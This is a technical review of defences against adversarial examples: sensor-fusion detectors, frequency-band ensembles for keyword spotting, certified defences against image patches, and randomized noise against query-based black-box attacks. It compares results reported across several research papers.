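The defence adds a small detector, the odd-one-out network, which compares the features the model extracts from each input. For three inputs, it outputs the probability that each is the attacked one and the probability that all three are clean.

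A new fusion layer then combines four small networks. Three of them each ignore a different input, and the fourth uses everything. The detector's probabilities o_i set how much each network e_i contributes:

$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{3} o_i\, e_i(z_{-i}) \;+\; o_4\, e_4(z_1,z_2,z_3)$$

If the detector outputs a 95% probability that the attacker changed the camera image, the network that does not use the camera gets a weight of 0.95. The three networks that use the camera share the other 0.05.

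Yang and colleagues trained the detector and the fusion layer on PGD attacks against the whole defended model, with each attack changing only one of the model's inputs. They kept the feature extractors fixed, so they trained about 3% of the model's parameters on KITTI but about 65% on EPIC-Kitchens.

The table gives accuracy for EPIC-Kitchens and CMU-MOSI, and average precision for detecting cars on KITTI. The last column gives the score of a model trained without the attacked input, which is what a defence could achieve if it always detected which input was attacked.

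| Task | Attacked input | Ordinary fusion | Best earlier defence | Odd-one-out | Attacked input left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EPIC-Kitchens, actions | Frames | 0.0% | 6.6% | 16.8% | 21.9% |
| | Motion | 0.0% | 14.3% | 22.1% | 23.8% |
| | Audio | 0.0% | 8.0% | 22.1% | 25.6% |
| KITTI, cars | Colour image | 14.3% | 57.2% | 85.1% | 90.4% |
| | Lidar depth | 1.6% | 46.5% | 87.8% | 93.2% |
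| | Stereo depth | 3.6% | 41.6% | 89.8% | 92.8% |
| CMU-MOSI, two labels | Audio | 56.9% | 69.3% | 73.2% | 78.6% |
| | Video | 51.2% | 64.2% | 69.9% | 73.4% |
| | Text | 39.5% | 59.4% | 66.1% | 69.8% |

Yang and colleagues report that, across all their measures, their defence outperformed earlier ones by 7.8–25.2 points on EPIC-Kitchens and 19.7–48.2 on KITTI. Their abstract gives a range of 1.6–6.7 points for CMU-MOSI, though the smallest gain under attack in their results is 2.55. Clean accuracy rose slightly on EPIC-Kitchens and CMU-MOSI, while clean precision on KITTI fell by 1.6–3.0 points compared with ordinary fusion.

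The detector works best when its inputs contain overlapping information. On KITTI, where all three inputs show where objects are, it was right 93–98% of the time. On EPIC-Kitchens, where the audio gives less information about the video, it wrongly flagged a third of the clean clips.

These results should be treated as upper limits because the attack used only ten steps of PGD. Similarly short attacks made ADP look more robust than it was. A longer attack might find changes that mislead the classifier and are consistent enough to pass the detector.

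The inputs are also less separate than the threat model assumes. On KITTI, the colour image and the stereo depth map both come from cameras, and on EPIC-Kitchens, motion is computed from the video frames. A sticker on a real car could change two of the three inputs at once, and if those changes were consistent with each other, the detector might flag the clean input as the inconsistent one. Yang and colleagues leave attacks on several inputs and attacks with physical objects to future work.

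### What a random choice of sensor would add

The odd-one-out defence relies on redundancy for protection. It makes no random choices when it runs, so even an attacker who knows everything about the model has none to predict.

Choosing one of three sensors at random, like choosing one of three models at random, would beat a majority vote only when the attacker can fool exactly two of the three.

Relying on fewer inputs can also lower clean accuracy. On EPIC-Kitchens, leaving out the video frames lowers accuracy from 30.2% to 21.9%, even with the other two inputs intact. Gao and colleagues wanted subproblems that the model solves well individually, and this task's inputs don't meet that condition. KITTI's inputs come much closer, since leaving one out reduces the score for cars by at most about three points.

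### EKOS: different frequency bands for different models

Speech carries much of the same information in several frequency bands, so a defender who has only microphones can still give models different inputs. Ahmed, Shumailov and colleagues used this property to build a defence called EKOS, described in *Towards More Robust Keyword Spotting for Voice Assistants*. Keyword spotting means recognising the word that wakes a voice assistant, such as "Alexa". The attacker hides a signal in music or other sound to wake the assistant. Three of the four EKOS researchers also worked on the 2022 paper by Gao and colleagues.

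EKOS divides the spectrum into three low bands (0–750, 700–1,700 and 1,650–2,900 Hz) and three high bands (2,850–4,350, 4,300–6,050 and 6,000–8,000 Hz). A filter lets through one low band and one high band, which gives nine possible filters. EKOS then works in three steps:

1. Each device in the room, such as a phone or laptop, picks a filter at random and applies it to what its microphone hears.
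2. The device picks a network architecture at random and runs the version trained on that filter.
3. The voice assistant collects the answers and takes a majority vote.

An attacker must fool three of the five models with the same sound to control their vote. If those three used entirely separate frequency bands and each needed a change of length 1, the combined change would have length √3, or about 1.7. The attack is still possible, but it requires a larger change that is easier to hear.

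Ahmed and colleagues describe this added difficulty as provable, but their argument requires the models' gradients to be linearly independent. They encourage this by limiting the overlap between filters and using different architectures.

The filters still share bands, which could help an attacker. Six of the nine contain one of the two lowest bands, which together cover 0–1,700 Hz, about a fifth of the spectrum. If changing one of a model's two bands were enough to fool it, as changing one input was for ordinary fusion models, an attacker could fool models using those six filters by changing only the two lowest bands. If five devices chose their filters independently and voted, the attack would then fool a majority of them 79% of the time. The paper doesn't test whether changing one band is enough.

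### How EKOS performed

Ahmed and colleagues tested EKOS on short spoken words with 12 possible labels. Filtering made each model less accurate, but voting over five models raised accuracy by about six points, to nearly the level without filters.

In simulated rooms, the larger the ensemble, the larger the budget a white-box attacker needed to cause the same rate of false activations. EKOS also weakened a method that hides the attack beneath the loudest frequencies of the original sound, because a model in the ensemble may not receive those frequencies.

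The attack targeted the sum of the models' scores, and the same kind of attack had made BAT look more robust than it was. An attack that targeted the models one at a time, as ARC does, might succeed with a smaller perturbation.

They then played 90 adversarial examples through a loudspeaker to five devices that used the same models and filters the attack had targeted. In simulation, these examples had reduced accuracy to 0%.

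| Attack | Range for single devices | Vote of five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 28.7–39.0% | 46.9% |
| PGD averaged over simulated rooms | 34.0–48.9% | 54.3% |

Under plain PGD, the average single device got 34% right and the vote added 13 points, so the real room disrupted the attack more than the vote did. The simulated rooms only approximated the real one, and a better model of it would probably make the attack stronger.

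Accuracy rose further when the devices drew new filters and architectures at random. Like the padding test with four positions, this test measures whether an attack on one draw works on another. Nine filters and the four architectures in this test give only 36 combinations, few enough for an attacker to include them all when computing the attack, and it isn't clear how much of the extra accuracy would remain in that case.

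EKOS can also randomly shift the edges of the filters by up to 200 Hz. This is much closer to the random transformations that Gao and colleagues criticise, and it also reduces accuracy on clean inputs. For one architecture, on a single assistant with four microphones, the shift lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 77.0%. Choosing among fixed filters reduces clean accuracy less because a separate model is trained for each filter.

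In a test on five Amazon Echo devices, voting without filters gave almost no protection once the attack reached every microphone clearly. With every device one metre from the loudspeaker, existing adversarial examples woke individual devices between 0 and 90% of the time, with an average of 47%, and woke the ensemble 45% of the time. When the devices were at different distances, the examples woke the nearest one 70% of the time but never woke the ensemble, because most of the other devices were too far away to respond.

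### MMCert: random samples from every modality

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) randomises over all the modalities at once and obtains a certificate of robustness. It treats each input as a list of elements, such as pixels or frames, keeps a small random sample from every list, and classifies what remains. It repeats this many times and outputs the most common label.

The certificate depends on how often a sample misses everything the attacker changed. Suppose modality i has n_i elements, the defence keeps k_i of them, and the attacker changes r_i. The chance of missing all the changes is

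$$q = \prod_i \binom{n_i-r_i}{k_i}\Big/\binom{n_i}{k_i}$$

On those draws the model receives exactly what it would have received without the attack, so its answer is the same. In the worst case, every other draw switches from the winning label to the runner-up. Let p_A and p_B be the two labels' shares of the vote before the attack. Apart from a tiny rounding correction, the answer cannot change if

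$$p_A - p_B \;\ge\; 2(1-q)$$

The random draws don't have to stay secret, as with the certificate for Gaussian noise. The attacker may also change every modality, so the certificate doesn't depend on any sensor staying clean.

Wang and colleagues tested emotion recognition on clips with 108 image frames and 79,380 audio frames, keeping 5 and 1,000 of them. Those numbers give the following requirements:

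| Frames changed in each modality | Draws that miss every change | Lead needed in the vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 78% | 43 points |
| 8 | 61% | 78 points |
| 10 | 54% | 93 points |

With eight changed frames in each modality, MMCert certified correct answers for more than 40% of clips, while randomized ablation, an earlier method that samples from one combined list, certified none. MMCert does better partly because it can keep a different share of each modality. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping fewer elements from whichever modality the attacker can change more.

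With ten changed frames in each, MMCert also certified nothing, but an attack wouldn't necessarily succeed. Wang and colleagues used only 100 draws per clip, and with their error allowance even a unanimous vote proves a lead of no more than about 85 points. Randomized ablation needed a lead of about 92 points at eight frames, so it certified 0% for the same reason. More draws might raise both results.

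The certificate covers only very sparse changes. Eight audio frames are 0.01% of the recording, while a sound played in the room would change almost every frame. In a second task, finding the road using a colour image and a depth image, MMCert kept 9,000 colour pixels and 1,000 depth pixels out of 465,750 in each image. Once an attacker can change about 32 pixels in each image, more than half of the draws include a changed pixel, and no vote can be certified.

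MMCert and the odd-one-out network therefore defend against nearly opposite attackers. The odd-one-out network is meant to detect an attacker who makes small changes throughout one input. MMCert covers any change to a few elements of every input, but its guarantee no longer holds if the attacker can alter one sensor completely.

### Attacking a fusion model through its camera

Self-driving cars often combine a camera with lidar, and researchers have long treated the second sensor as a safeguard. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked six models that combine the two sensors, using only a printed patch in the camera's view. They chose the camera because it contributes less than lidar to 3D object detection, and because a patch is much cheaper than equipment for deceiving lidar.

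Five of the six models fuse features, merging what they extract from both sensors into one internal representation before detecting anything. The sixth uses image features to enrich the lidar data. In either design, a disturbance from the camera can spread into the combined features and change the final detections.

A patch on the road made two of six models miss objects around it. Mean average precision fell from 0.824 to 0.353 for one and from 0.886 to 0.553 for the other. The other four models hardly changed, so resistance to this attack depends on how a model combines its sensor data.

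A patch on the target object worked against all six models. The average detection score for the object fell from 0.728 to 0.156, although the lidar data was unaltered. The same attack on a camera-only model lowered the score from 0.955 to 0.095, so adding lidar reduced the damage only modestly. Cheng and colleagues also photographed people with a physical patch and combined the pictures with unaltered lidar data from a similar scene. The average score for a pedestrian fell from 0.672 to 0.217.

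An odd-one-out network would be less effective here because there are only two sensors. A disagreement between them shows that something is wrong, but not which sensor to ignore. Yang and colleagues limit their method to three or more inputs.

### One object that fools both sensors

Redundancy fails if the attacker can fool every sensor at once. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, fooled a camera and a lidar with a single 3D-printed object. Changing an object's shape alters both the camera image and the pattern of laser reflections, whereas a sticker changes its colour, which lidar barely registers.

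They moved points on the surface of a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone. To obtain gradients, they simulated how each change would appear to both sensors and replaced steps without a usable gradient with smooth approximations. The finished cone looked slightly worn.

The objects escaped detection in more than 90% of cases, across three types of object, two open-source driving systems and 100 recorded scenes per object. Objects designed to evade one fusion method also evaded another about 75% of the time. In a simulator, a car running Baidu's Apollo system hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

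An attacker can also keep the sensors consistent with each other. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, describe earlier "frustum attacks", which plant false lidar points that agree with what the camera sees, so a detector that looks for disagreement would have little to detect. They also simulate an attack that combines an infrared laser with false lidar signals to create an object that isn't there.

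Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found that only a few examined sensor fusion. The evidence on joint attacks is therefore thin, and much of it comes from simulation. Khan and colleagues also report a lack of defences that check whether sensors agree, although Yang and colleagues had already tested one on driving data.

The available evidence counts against choosing a sensor at random. Cao and colleagues placed a printed object at 20 random positions in a miniature road scene, and 85–90% of the time neither the camera nor the lidar detected it. A car that relied on one of the two at random would have missed it just as often.

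## Random crops and image patches

A defender with only one camera can still split the picture into regions and classify each one separately. This works best against an attacker who can alter only one region.

A patch attacker can set the pixels in one small square of an image to any values and choose where the square goes, but can't change the rest of the image. The perturbation budget therefore limits the area of the change but not its strength. A printed sticker on a road sign is a typical example. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, cite an attack that cut accuracy on ImageNet to 0% with a patch covering 2% of the photograph. They also report that a stronger attack reduced the best practical defence of the time to 14% accuracy, which helps explain the interest in certificates.

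### A vote over random crops

*Certified Robustness Against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Randomized Cropping* (Lin, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2021) describes the random-cropping method that Gao and colleagues' blog post cites. The method classifies random crops of the image separately and returns the most common label. Because an adversarial patch can touch only some of the crops, the defender can bound its effect on the vote.

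The reasoning behind MMCert's certificate applies here too. If the patch touches a share Δ of all possible crops, and p_A and p_B are again the top two labels' shares of the vote before the attack, the answer is safe when

$$p_A - p_B > 2\Delta$$

If every position inside the image is equally likely, the most that a patch m pixels wide can touch, for crops s pixels wide and an image n pixels wide, is

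$$\Delta = \Big(\frac{m+s-1}{n-s+1}\Big)^2$$

On a 32×32 CIFAR-10 image, a 5×5 patch can overlap 14% of all 6×6 crops, 37% of 10×10 crops and 58% of 12×12 crops. With 12×12 crops, even a unanimous vote cannot certify the prediction, because the attacker may control more than half of the votes. The largest crops that allow a certificate here are 11×11, and each shows the classifier 12% of the image.

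Like MMCert's samples, the crops don't have to be secret. A defender could draw 100 crops once, publish them, and count how many each patch position touches, which would give an exact certificate for those 100 crops. Choosing crops at random only saves the defender from classifying every possible crop.

Lin and colleagues report that their method has higher certified accuracy and makes faster predictions than earlier patch defences on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also report that it works particularly well when the patch is rotated or distorted, as a real sticker would be. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) also ranks the method above Levine and Feizi's in certified accuracy and speed, with comparable clean accuracy.

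### Counting every band

Levine and Feizi's defence keeps one vertical band or square block of the image, blanks out the rest and classifies what remains. It repeats this for every possible position, with bands wrapping around the edge, and returns the most common label. An image 32 pixels wide has only 32 bands of a given width, so the defender can classify every one instead of taking a random sample.

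A patch m pixels wide touches m + s − 1 bands of width s. With bands 4 pixels wide, a 5-pixel patch touches 8 of the 32. The patch can move one vote per touched band from the winner to the runner-up, so any lead of more than 16 votes is safe.

| Vote before the attack | Worst case after it | Certified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 to 7 | 17 to 15 | Yes |
| 24 to 8 | 16 to 16 | Only if the tie-break favours the winner |
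| 23 to 9 | 15 to 17 | No |

Bands work better than scattered pixels because the attacker's pixels are all next to each other. A 4-pixel band keeps 128 of the image's 1,024 pixels and overlaps the patch a quarter of the time. If the defender picked 128 pixels independently, at least one would fall inside the patch 97% of the time.

Levine and Feizi also tested a version that samples bands at random. It certified 50.4% of their CIFAR-10 validation images, compared with 57.4% for exact counting, each with its best band width. Part of the gap is estimation error, which more samples would reduce. The rest arises because the sampled version estimates only the winner's share and assumes that all other votes go to a single rival. Suppose the winner has 19 votes and no other label has more than 2. Exact counting can certify this image because the winner still leads 11 to 10 in the worst case. The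 sampled version has to allow for a rival with 13 votes, so it can't certify the image.

Exact counting certified 57.6% of CIFAR-10 test images against 5-pixel patches, with 83.8% clean accuracy. On ImageNet, it certified 13.9% against patches covering 2% of the image, with 44.6% clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 version classifies 32 views of each image, compared with 10,000 to 100,000 for the earlier method that samples scattered pixels.

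The rule can also reject images that are safe. Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, check each patch position separately and count only the votes that a patch there could change. If the nine dissenting bands in the earlier 23-to-9 vote are spread evenly across the image, any eight neighbouring bands include at least two that already vote for the rival, so the attacker can change at most six votes. The worst case is then 17 to 15, and the image is certified. Checking each position separately raised certified accuracy by about three points without changing the model.

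They also found that vertical bands defend poorly against wide, short patches. A patch 24 pixels wide and one pixel high has about the same area as the 5-pixel square, but it touches 27 of the 32 bands. The band method's certified accuracy against such patches fell to nearly 0%. The count of bands that a patch can touch is exact only for the patch shape the defender assumed, and an attacker has no reason to keep to that shape.

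### From votes to masks

Classifying every band separately is slow, and a classifier that sees an eighth of an image makes many mistakes. Later defences tackled both problems.

PatchGuard, from 2020, uses a network whose local scores each depend on a small window of the image. It masks suspicious local scores before averaging, so that a patch can't change the prediction through a few extreme values. Metzen and Yatsura's own defence, BagCert, uses a similar network but reduces each local score to a yes or no. It needs only one pass through the network and certified 60% of CIFAR-10 images against 5×5-pixel patches, with 86% clean accuracy. On ImageNet, it certified 22.9% of images against patches covering 2% of the image.

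Salman (2022), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, kept the vote over bands but replaced the classifier with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a list of small squares and so can skip the blank ones. According to the 2022 survey, this gave much stronger guarantees at roughly the clean accuracy and speed of an ordinary model. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, still consider the loss of clean accuracy a drawback of all such voting methods.

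*PatchCleanser* (2021) reverses the procedure by hiding a small part of the image and showing the classifier the rest. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, describe a version for 32-pixel images and 5-pixel patches. It has 36 masks, each 9 pixels wide, arranged so that at least one completely covers the patch wherever it is. The defence then works as follows:

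1. It applies each mask in turn and classifies the result. If all 36 answers agree, it returns that label.
2. Otherwise, it takes each mask whose answer differs from the majority, leaves it in place and adds every possible second mask. If the answer never changes, it returns that answer.
3. If no mask passes this test, it returns the majority label.

The defender can certify a clean image by checking that the classifier gives the right label under all 666 single masks and pairs. The defence will then return the right label even if an attacker adds a patch to the image. One mask, M, covers the patch completely, so the classifier gives the right label with M in place, whatever the second mask hides. A mask that gives a wrong label can't pass step 2, because adding M as the second mask restores the right one. If most masks give a wrong label, M's label differs from the majority and M passes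 step 2, so the defence returns the right label.

A vote over bands needs most of the views to be free of the patch, while PatchCleanser needs only one. PatchCleanser can therefore show the classifier much more of the image. A single 9-pixel mask hides 8% of the image, whereas showing only a 4-pixel band hides 88%.

### The best certified results

Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared several of these defences in *CertMask*, with patches that cover 2% of an ImageNet photograph or 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image.

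| Defence | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, certified | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Levine and Feizi | 44.4% | 14.0% | 83.9% | 56.2% |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 83.9% | 47.3% |
| PatchCleanser, ResNet | 81.6% | 53.0% | 97.8% | 78.8% |
| PatchCleanser, vision transformer | 83.9% | 62.1% | 98.7% | 89.1% |
| CertMask, vision transformer | 84.5% | 75.5% | 98.8% | 96.4% |

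None of these defences makes a random choice when it runs; in this line of work, only random cropping does. Lyu and colleagues describe PatchCleanser's masks as randomized, but the algorithm Saxena and colleagues set out uses a fixed grid.

The undefended vision transformer has 84.8% clean accuracy on ImageNet. PatchCleanser lowers this by less than one point and provides a guarantee for 62.1% of images. Some of its lead over the older methods comes from a better network, but even with a ResNet it certifies twice as many images as PatchGuard.

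CertMask's figures are less certain. It uses a single round of masks, placed so that exactly six cover any given patch. If the answers disagree and one label appears exactly six times, CertMask returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the majority label. Lyu and colleagues prove that their masks cover every patch position often enough, but this doesn't seem to be sufficient for the voting rule to work. Suppose a patch makes the model answer "seal" for a penguin. The six covering masks restore "penguin", and so does a seventh mask that hides only half of the patch. "Penguin" now has seven votes, no label has exactly six, and the majority label is "seal". PatchCleanser uses a second round of masks to settle such disagreements. Until someone shows how CertMask's certificate excludes this case, PatchCleanser's 62.1% is safer to rely on.

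These certificates also apply to clean test images, but a deployed system's input may already contain a patch. PatchCleanser can recover the right label from a patched image, but Zhou and colleagues prove that it can't certify that image. Their defence, MRCert, uses up to four masks at once. It looks for one mask that keeps the predicted label the same whichever three masks are added, which suggests that the first mask has removed the patch. They report certifying 35.1% of ImageNet inputs with a patch size of 16 pixels, while the best earlier method in their comparison certified none.

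All of this assumes a single patch no larger than the defender planned for. PatchCleanser's guarantee would no longer hold if there were a second patch outside the mask.

### Invariance without losing the protection

PatchCleanser gets stronger as the classifier learns to ignore its masks. Saxena and colleagues found that its certified accuracy on German traffic signs was only 4.8% with an ordinary ResNet-50, but rose to 60.0% when they trained the same network on images with two random masks. Clean accuracy with the defence fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. BaRT, by contrast, lost nearly all its protection when Gao and colleagues trained the model to ignore its transformations.

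Blurring an attacked image or adding noise to it leaves some of the attacker's pattern in place, so a model that ignores the blur or noise may still respond to the pattern. A mask that covers the whole patch removes the pattern entirely. The masked image is then identical to the clean image with the same mask, which the model has been trained to label correctly.

The classifier therefore can't be invariant on every input, so it doesn't meet the condition that the argument from full invariance requires. For a certified image, any patch that fools the undefended model must produce at least one disagreement, because the mask over the patch restores the original label. The answers stay the same on the clean image and vary on the attacked one, which is the second form of decoupling that Gao and colleagues asked for. Here that behaviour is proven, and the defence makes no random draws when it runs.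 Randomness helps only in training, where it exposes the network to many combinations of masks.

Traffic signs also show how this can fail. Before the special training, the smaller of the two networks that Saxena and colleagues tested had error rates of about 3% with masks at the edge of a sign and 50–59% with the four masks over the centre. The defence certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs, because signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same once the digits are hidden. Training raised the overall figures a great deal, but it cannot recover a digit if nothing outside the mask reveals it.

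Saxena and colleagues also tested the defence against actual patches, and its accuracy rose from 74.6% to 85.7% after the training. Those patches targeted the undefended model, so a patch designed for the whole defence could lower accuracy further, though not on the certified images. The researchers trained each network once and tested on 2,000 images, so small differences between results may not be reliable.

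### Why small changes everywhere defeat it

An attacker who may change every pixel by up to 8/255 can alter all 32 bands. The vote-count certificate would then require a lead of more than 64 votes, which is impossible with only 32 votes. PatchCleanser's masks don't help either, since each one leaves more than 90% of the attacker's changes uncovered.

Dividing the image into crops doesn't force this attacker to change each crop less, because the limit of 8/255 applies to each pixel separately. A limit on the total length of the change would make the task somewhat harder, as with EKOS's frequency bands. But a classifier that sees only one band may be easier to fool than one that sees the whole image, so the defender might gain nothing.

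The crops also pass through the same classifier, so a pattern that fools it on one crop can fool it on others. This is why Athalye and colleagues could break random cropping by averaging gradients over many crops. When Levine and Feizi tested their own defence with a 50-step attack on every pixel, the defence was slightly less accurate than an undefended network.

Image regions are independent only in the sense that a sticker in one corner doesn't alter the pixels in another. This is enough for the certificates, because they assume the classifier will misclassify every region the patch touches. They don't require the classifier to have different weaknesses in different regions, and cropping doesn't create such differences.

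Picking one region at random, as Gao and colleagues suggest in their appendix, would lose part of this advantage. In the 25-to-7 example, a randomly chosen band could be right as little as 53% of the time under attack, while the full vote is always right. With a 23-to-9 vote, the attacker might win the vote, but a random band would still be right at least 47% of the time.

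## Noise against attackers who can only query the model

Most of the attackers in earlier sections computed gradients from the model's weights. An attacker who can only query the model has to find a useful direction by comparing outputs, and noise can hide the differences between them. This is why Gao and colleagues limit their criticism to white-box attackers.

### Estimating a direction from outputs

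Some services return a score for every label, while others return only the winning label. An attacker who sees scores can track the margin f(x), which is the score for the right label minus the highest score for any other. The model is wrong once the margin falls below zero. To learn which changes lower it, the attacker adds a small random probe to the image and measures the difference:

$$g = \frac{f(x+\mu u) - f(x)}{\mu}\,u$$

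Here u is a random pattern and μ sets the size of the probe. The average of g over many probes approximates the gradient, and an attack called NES follows this estimate much as PGD follows the true gradient. Other attacks try random changes and keep only those that reduce the margin. The Square attack, one of the most efficient of these, changes one square region of the image at a time.

Both methods rely on small differences. Suppose a probe lowers the margin from 0.400 to 0.398. If noise shifts each reading by about 0.002 in either direction, the attacker may see an increase and discard a helpful change.

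Now suppose the defender adds fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value on each query. Over short distances the model is roughly linear, so a random probe typically changes the margin by μ times the length of the gradient. The noise typically changes the difference between two readings by √2σ times the same length, so the gradient cancels out of the comparison. If the attacker averages k queries for each reading, the chance of seeing the wrong sign is

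$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\Big(\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{\mu\sqrt{k}}\Big)$$

| Noise relative to probe (σ/μ) | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 4.5% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 30.4% | 13.4% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 47.8% | 43.0% | 30.4% |

Averaging k queries reduces the noise by a factor of √k, so an attacker facing ten times the noise needs 100 times the queries to make equally reliable comparisons. The attacker can also strengthen the signal without extra queries by using a larger probe, but only while the model stays roughly linear over that distance.

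The gradient cancelling out also suggests why training on noise need not undo this protection. Training makes the model respond less to both the defender's noise and the attacker's probes, so the comparison stays equally hard.

### Noise on the input

*On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) reported that even a little noise on the input neutralises most query attacks. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) consider this an overestimate in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, because attackers can enlarge their probes. When noise and probes were both of size 0.01, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, the NES attack succeeded on almost every CIFAR-10 image.

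Qin and colleagues then tested larger noise, with and without fine-tuning on noisy images. The table shows success rates on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.05, or 12.75/255. The attacks could average repeated queries, and the researchers tuned the probe size and number of repeats to favour the attacker.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | NES succeeds | Square succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 96.6% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
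| Noise of 0.02 | 93.6% | 95.0% | 88.4% |
| Fine-tuning only | 91.7% | 59.3% | 93.9% |
| Fine-tuning and noise of 0.05 | 92.4% | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Adversarial training | 89.5% | 19.3% | 50.1% |
| Adversarial training and noise of 0.05 | 87.4% | 15.8% | 27.0% |

Noise alone gave little protection. Fine-tuning let the defender use more noise, and switching that noise on cut the Square attack's success by 32 points. Most of the improvement against NES came from fine-tuning, which works without random draws. Adversarial training protected better than noise or fine-tuning, but adding noise to it nearly halved the Square attack's remaining success and lowered clean accuracy by two points.

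The theory behind the defence is weaker than these results. Qin and colleagues derive an upper bound on the queries an attacker needs, which grows with the ratio of noise to probe, but an upper bound can't show that an attack must be slow. They also argue that averaging has a limited effect, because part of another upper bound remains however many queries the attacker averages. But with unlimited averaging, the attacker would learn the exact scores of the model averaged over its noise, and could then attack that model as if it had no noise.

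In their experiments, averaging ten queries for each reading of the model's output raised the Square attack's success on CIFAR-10 from 69.9% to 87.9%, within the same total of 10,000 queries. Averaging lowered the NES attack's success on ImageNet from 23.8% to 21.9%, probably because repeated queries left fewer for new steps.

### Noise inside the network

Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, add the noise to a hidden layer instead. The gradients no longer cancel, and the ratio of noise to signal becomes

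$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma\,\lVert\nabla_h f\rVert}{\mu\,\lVert\nabla_x f\rVert}$$

where ∇ₕf is the gradient with respect to the hidden layer and ∇ₓf the gradient with respect to the image. A defender can choose a layer where this ratio is high. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the ratio rose when they moved images one step towards misclassification, so the noise may become more disruptive as an attack proceeds.

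Their analysis assumes that the noise leaves the model's average output unchanged, and counts an attack as successful only if it changes the label given by that average. Every adversarial example for the original model therefore remains one for the defended model. The noise is a deliberate form of gradient masking, since it makes adversarial examples harder to find without removing any.

This noise can also hinder attackers who see only labels. Such an attacker looks for the direction in which the label changes closest to the original input, and tests each new direction at the shortest distance found so far. Near the decision boundary, noise can flip the label and make the attacker misjudge the direction.

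### Random Logit Scaling

A network computes a raw score for each label, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, multiply all the logits by one random factor c, drawn afresh for each query from a range such as 0.5 to 10. If p and p′ are the probabilities before and after scaling, any two labels i and j satisfy

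$$\frac{p'_i}{p'_j} = \Big(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\Big)^{c}$$

When c is positive, the right-hand side is greater than 1 exactly when label i already ranked above label j. The ranking therefore stays the same, and so does the predicted label.

The scores can still mislead an attacker. Suppose a change to the image reduces the right label's lead over the only other label from 1.0 to 0.9 logits. If c is 2 for the query before the change and 5 for the query after it, the reported probability of the right label rises from 88% to 99%, so the attacker discards a useful change.

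The model's label is invariant to the random scaling for every input, so clean accuracy stays the same and every adversarial example for the original model still works. White-box attackers and attackers who use only labels can both ignore the scaling, and Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge this for label-only attackers.

The experiments compared the defence with input noise and hidden-layer noise on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and allowing perturbations of up to 12.75/255 and up to 10,000 queries. SignHunter is an attack that estimates only the signs of the gradient.

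| Defence | Change in clean accuracy | NES | Square | SignHunter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Input noise of 0.02 | −3.4 points | 88.4% | 79.0% | 60.3% |
| Hidden-layer noise | −0.6 points | 84.9% | 70.9% | 45.1% |
| Scaling by 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 79.4% | 59.9% | 18.8% |
| Scaling by 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 73.0% | 43.1% | 17.9% |

Random scaling gave the best protection against all three attacks. Dashtbani and colleagues then let the Square attack average k queries for each reading:

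| k | Input noise of 0.02 | Hidden-layer noise | Scaling by 0.5 to 10 | Scaling by 0.5 to 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 57.0% | 58.9% | 40.5% | 36.3% |
| 10 | 74.2% | 71.6% | 55.5% | 42.5% |
| 25 | 94.9% | 84.9% | 62.5% | 75.7% |
| 100 | 84.9% | 83.9% | 74.1% | 73.2% |

The first two rows come from attacks of up to 1,000 steps on 2,000 images, and the last two from attacks on 1,000 images, so the rows aren't exactly comparable. At k = 100, a limit of 10,000 queries allows only 100 steps, which may be why success against input noise fell again. Averaging still roughly doubled the attack's success against the widest range of factors.

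Dashtbani and colleagues describe the protection as "genuine robustness" because, without averaging, going from 5,000 to 10,000 queries raised the attack's success rate by only about two points. Full invariance rules out such robustness, because the Square attack fooled the undefended model on every image it attacked, and the same altered images would fool the defended one.

An attacker may not even need averaging. The random factor multiplies every logit z, so it cancels in the ratio

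$$\frac{z_y - \max_{j\neq y} z_j}{\max_j z_j - \min_j z_j}$$

where y is the right label. With three or more labels, this ratio varies with the image and reaches zero exactly where the right label loses its lead. One query is enough to compute it, because the defended service returns the scaled logits. If a service returned probabilities instead, their logarithms would give the same ratio, unless a large factor had rounded the smallest ones to zero. Dashtbani and colleagues tested averaging instead, so their figures may greatly overstate the protection against an attacker who knows how the defence works.

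A service could get the same accuracy without randomness by returning only the label. Score-based attacks could not run without the scores, and Dashtbani and colleagues estimate that label-only attacks need thousands of queries instead of dozens. Random scaling is therefore useful only to a service whose users need scores, and it makes those scores less reliable. Expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, rose from 2.7% to 4.0% with the narrow scaling range and to 4.5% with the wide one.

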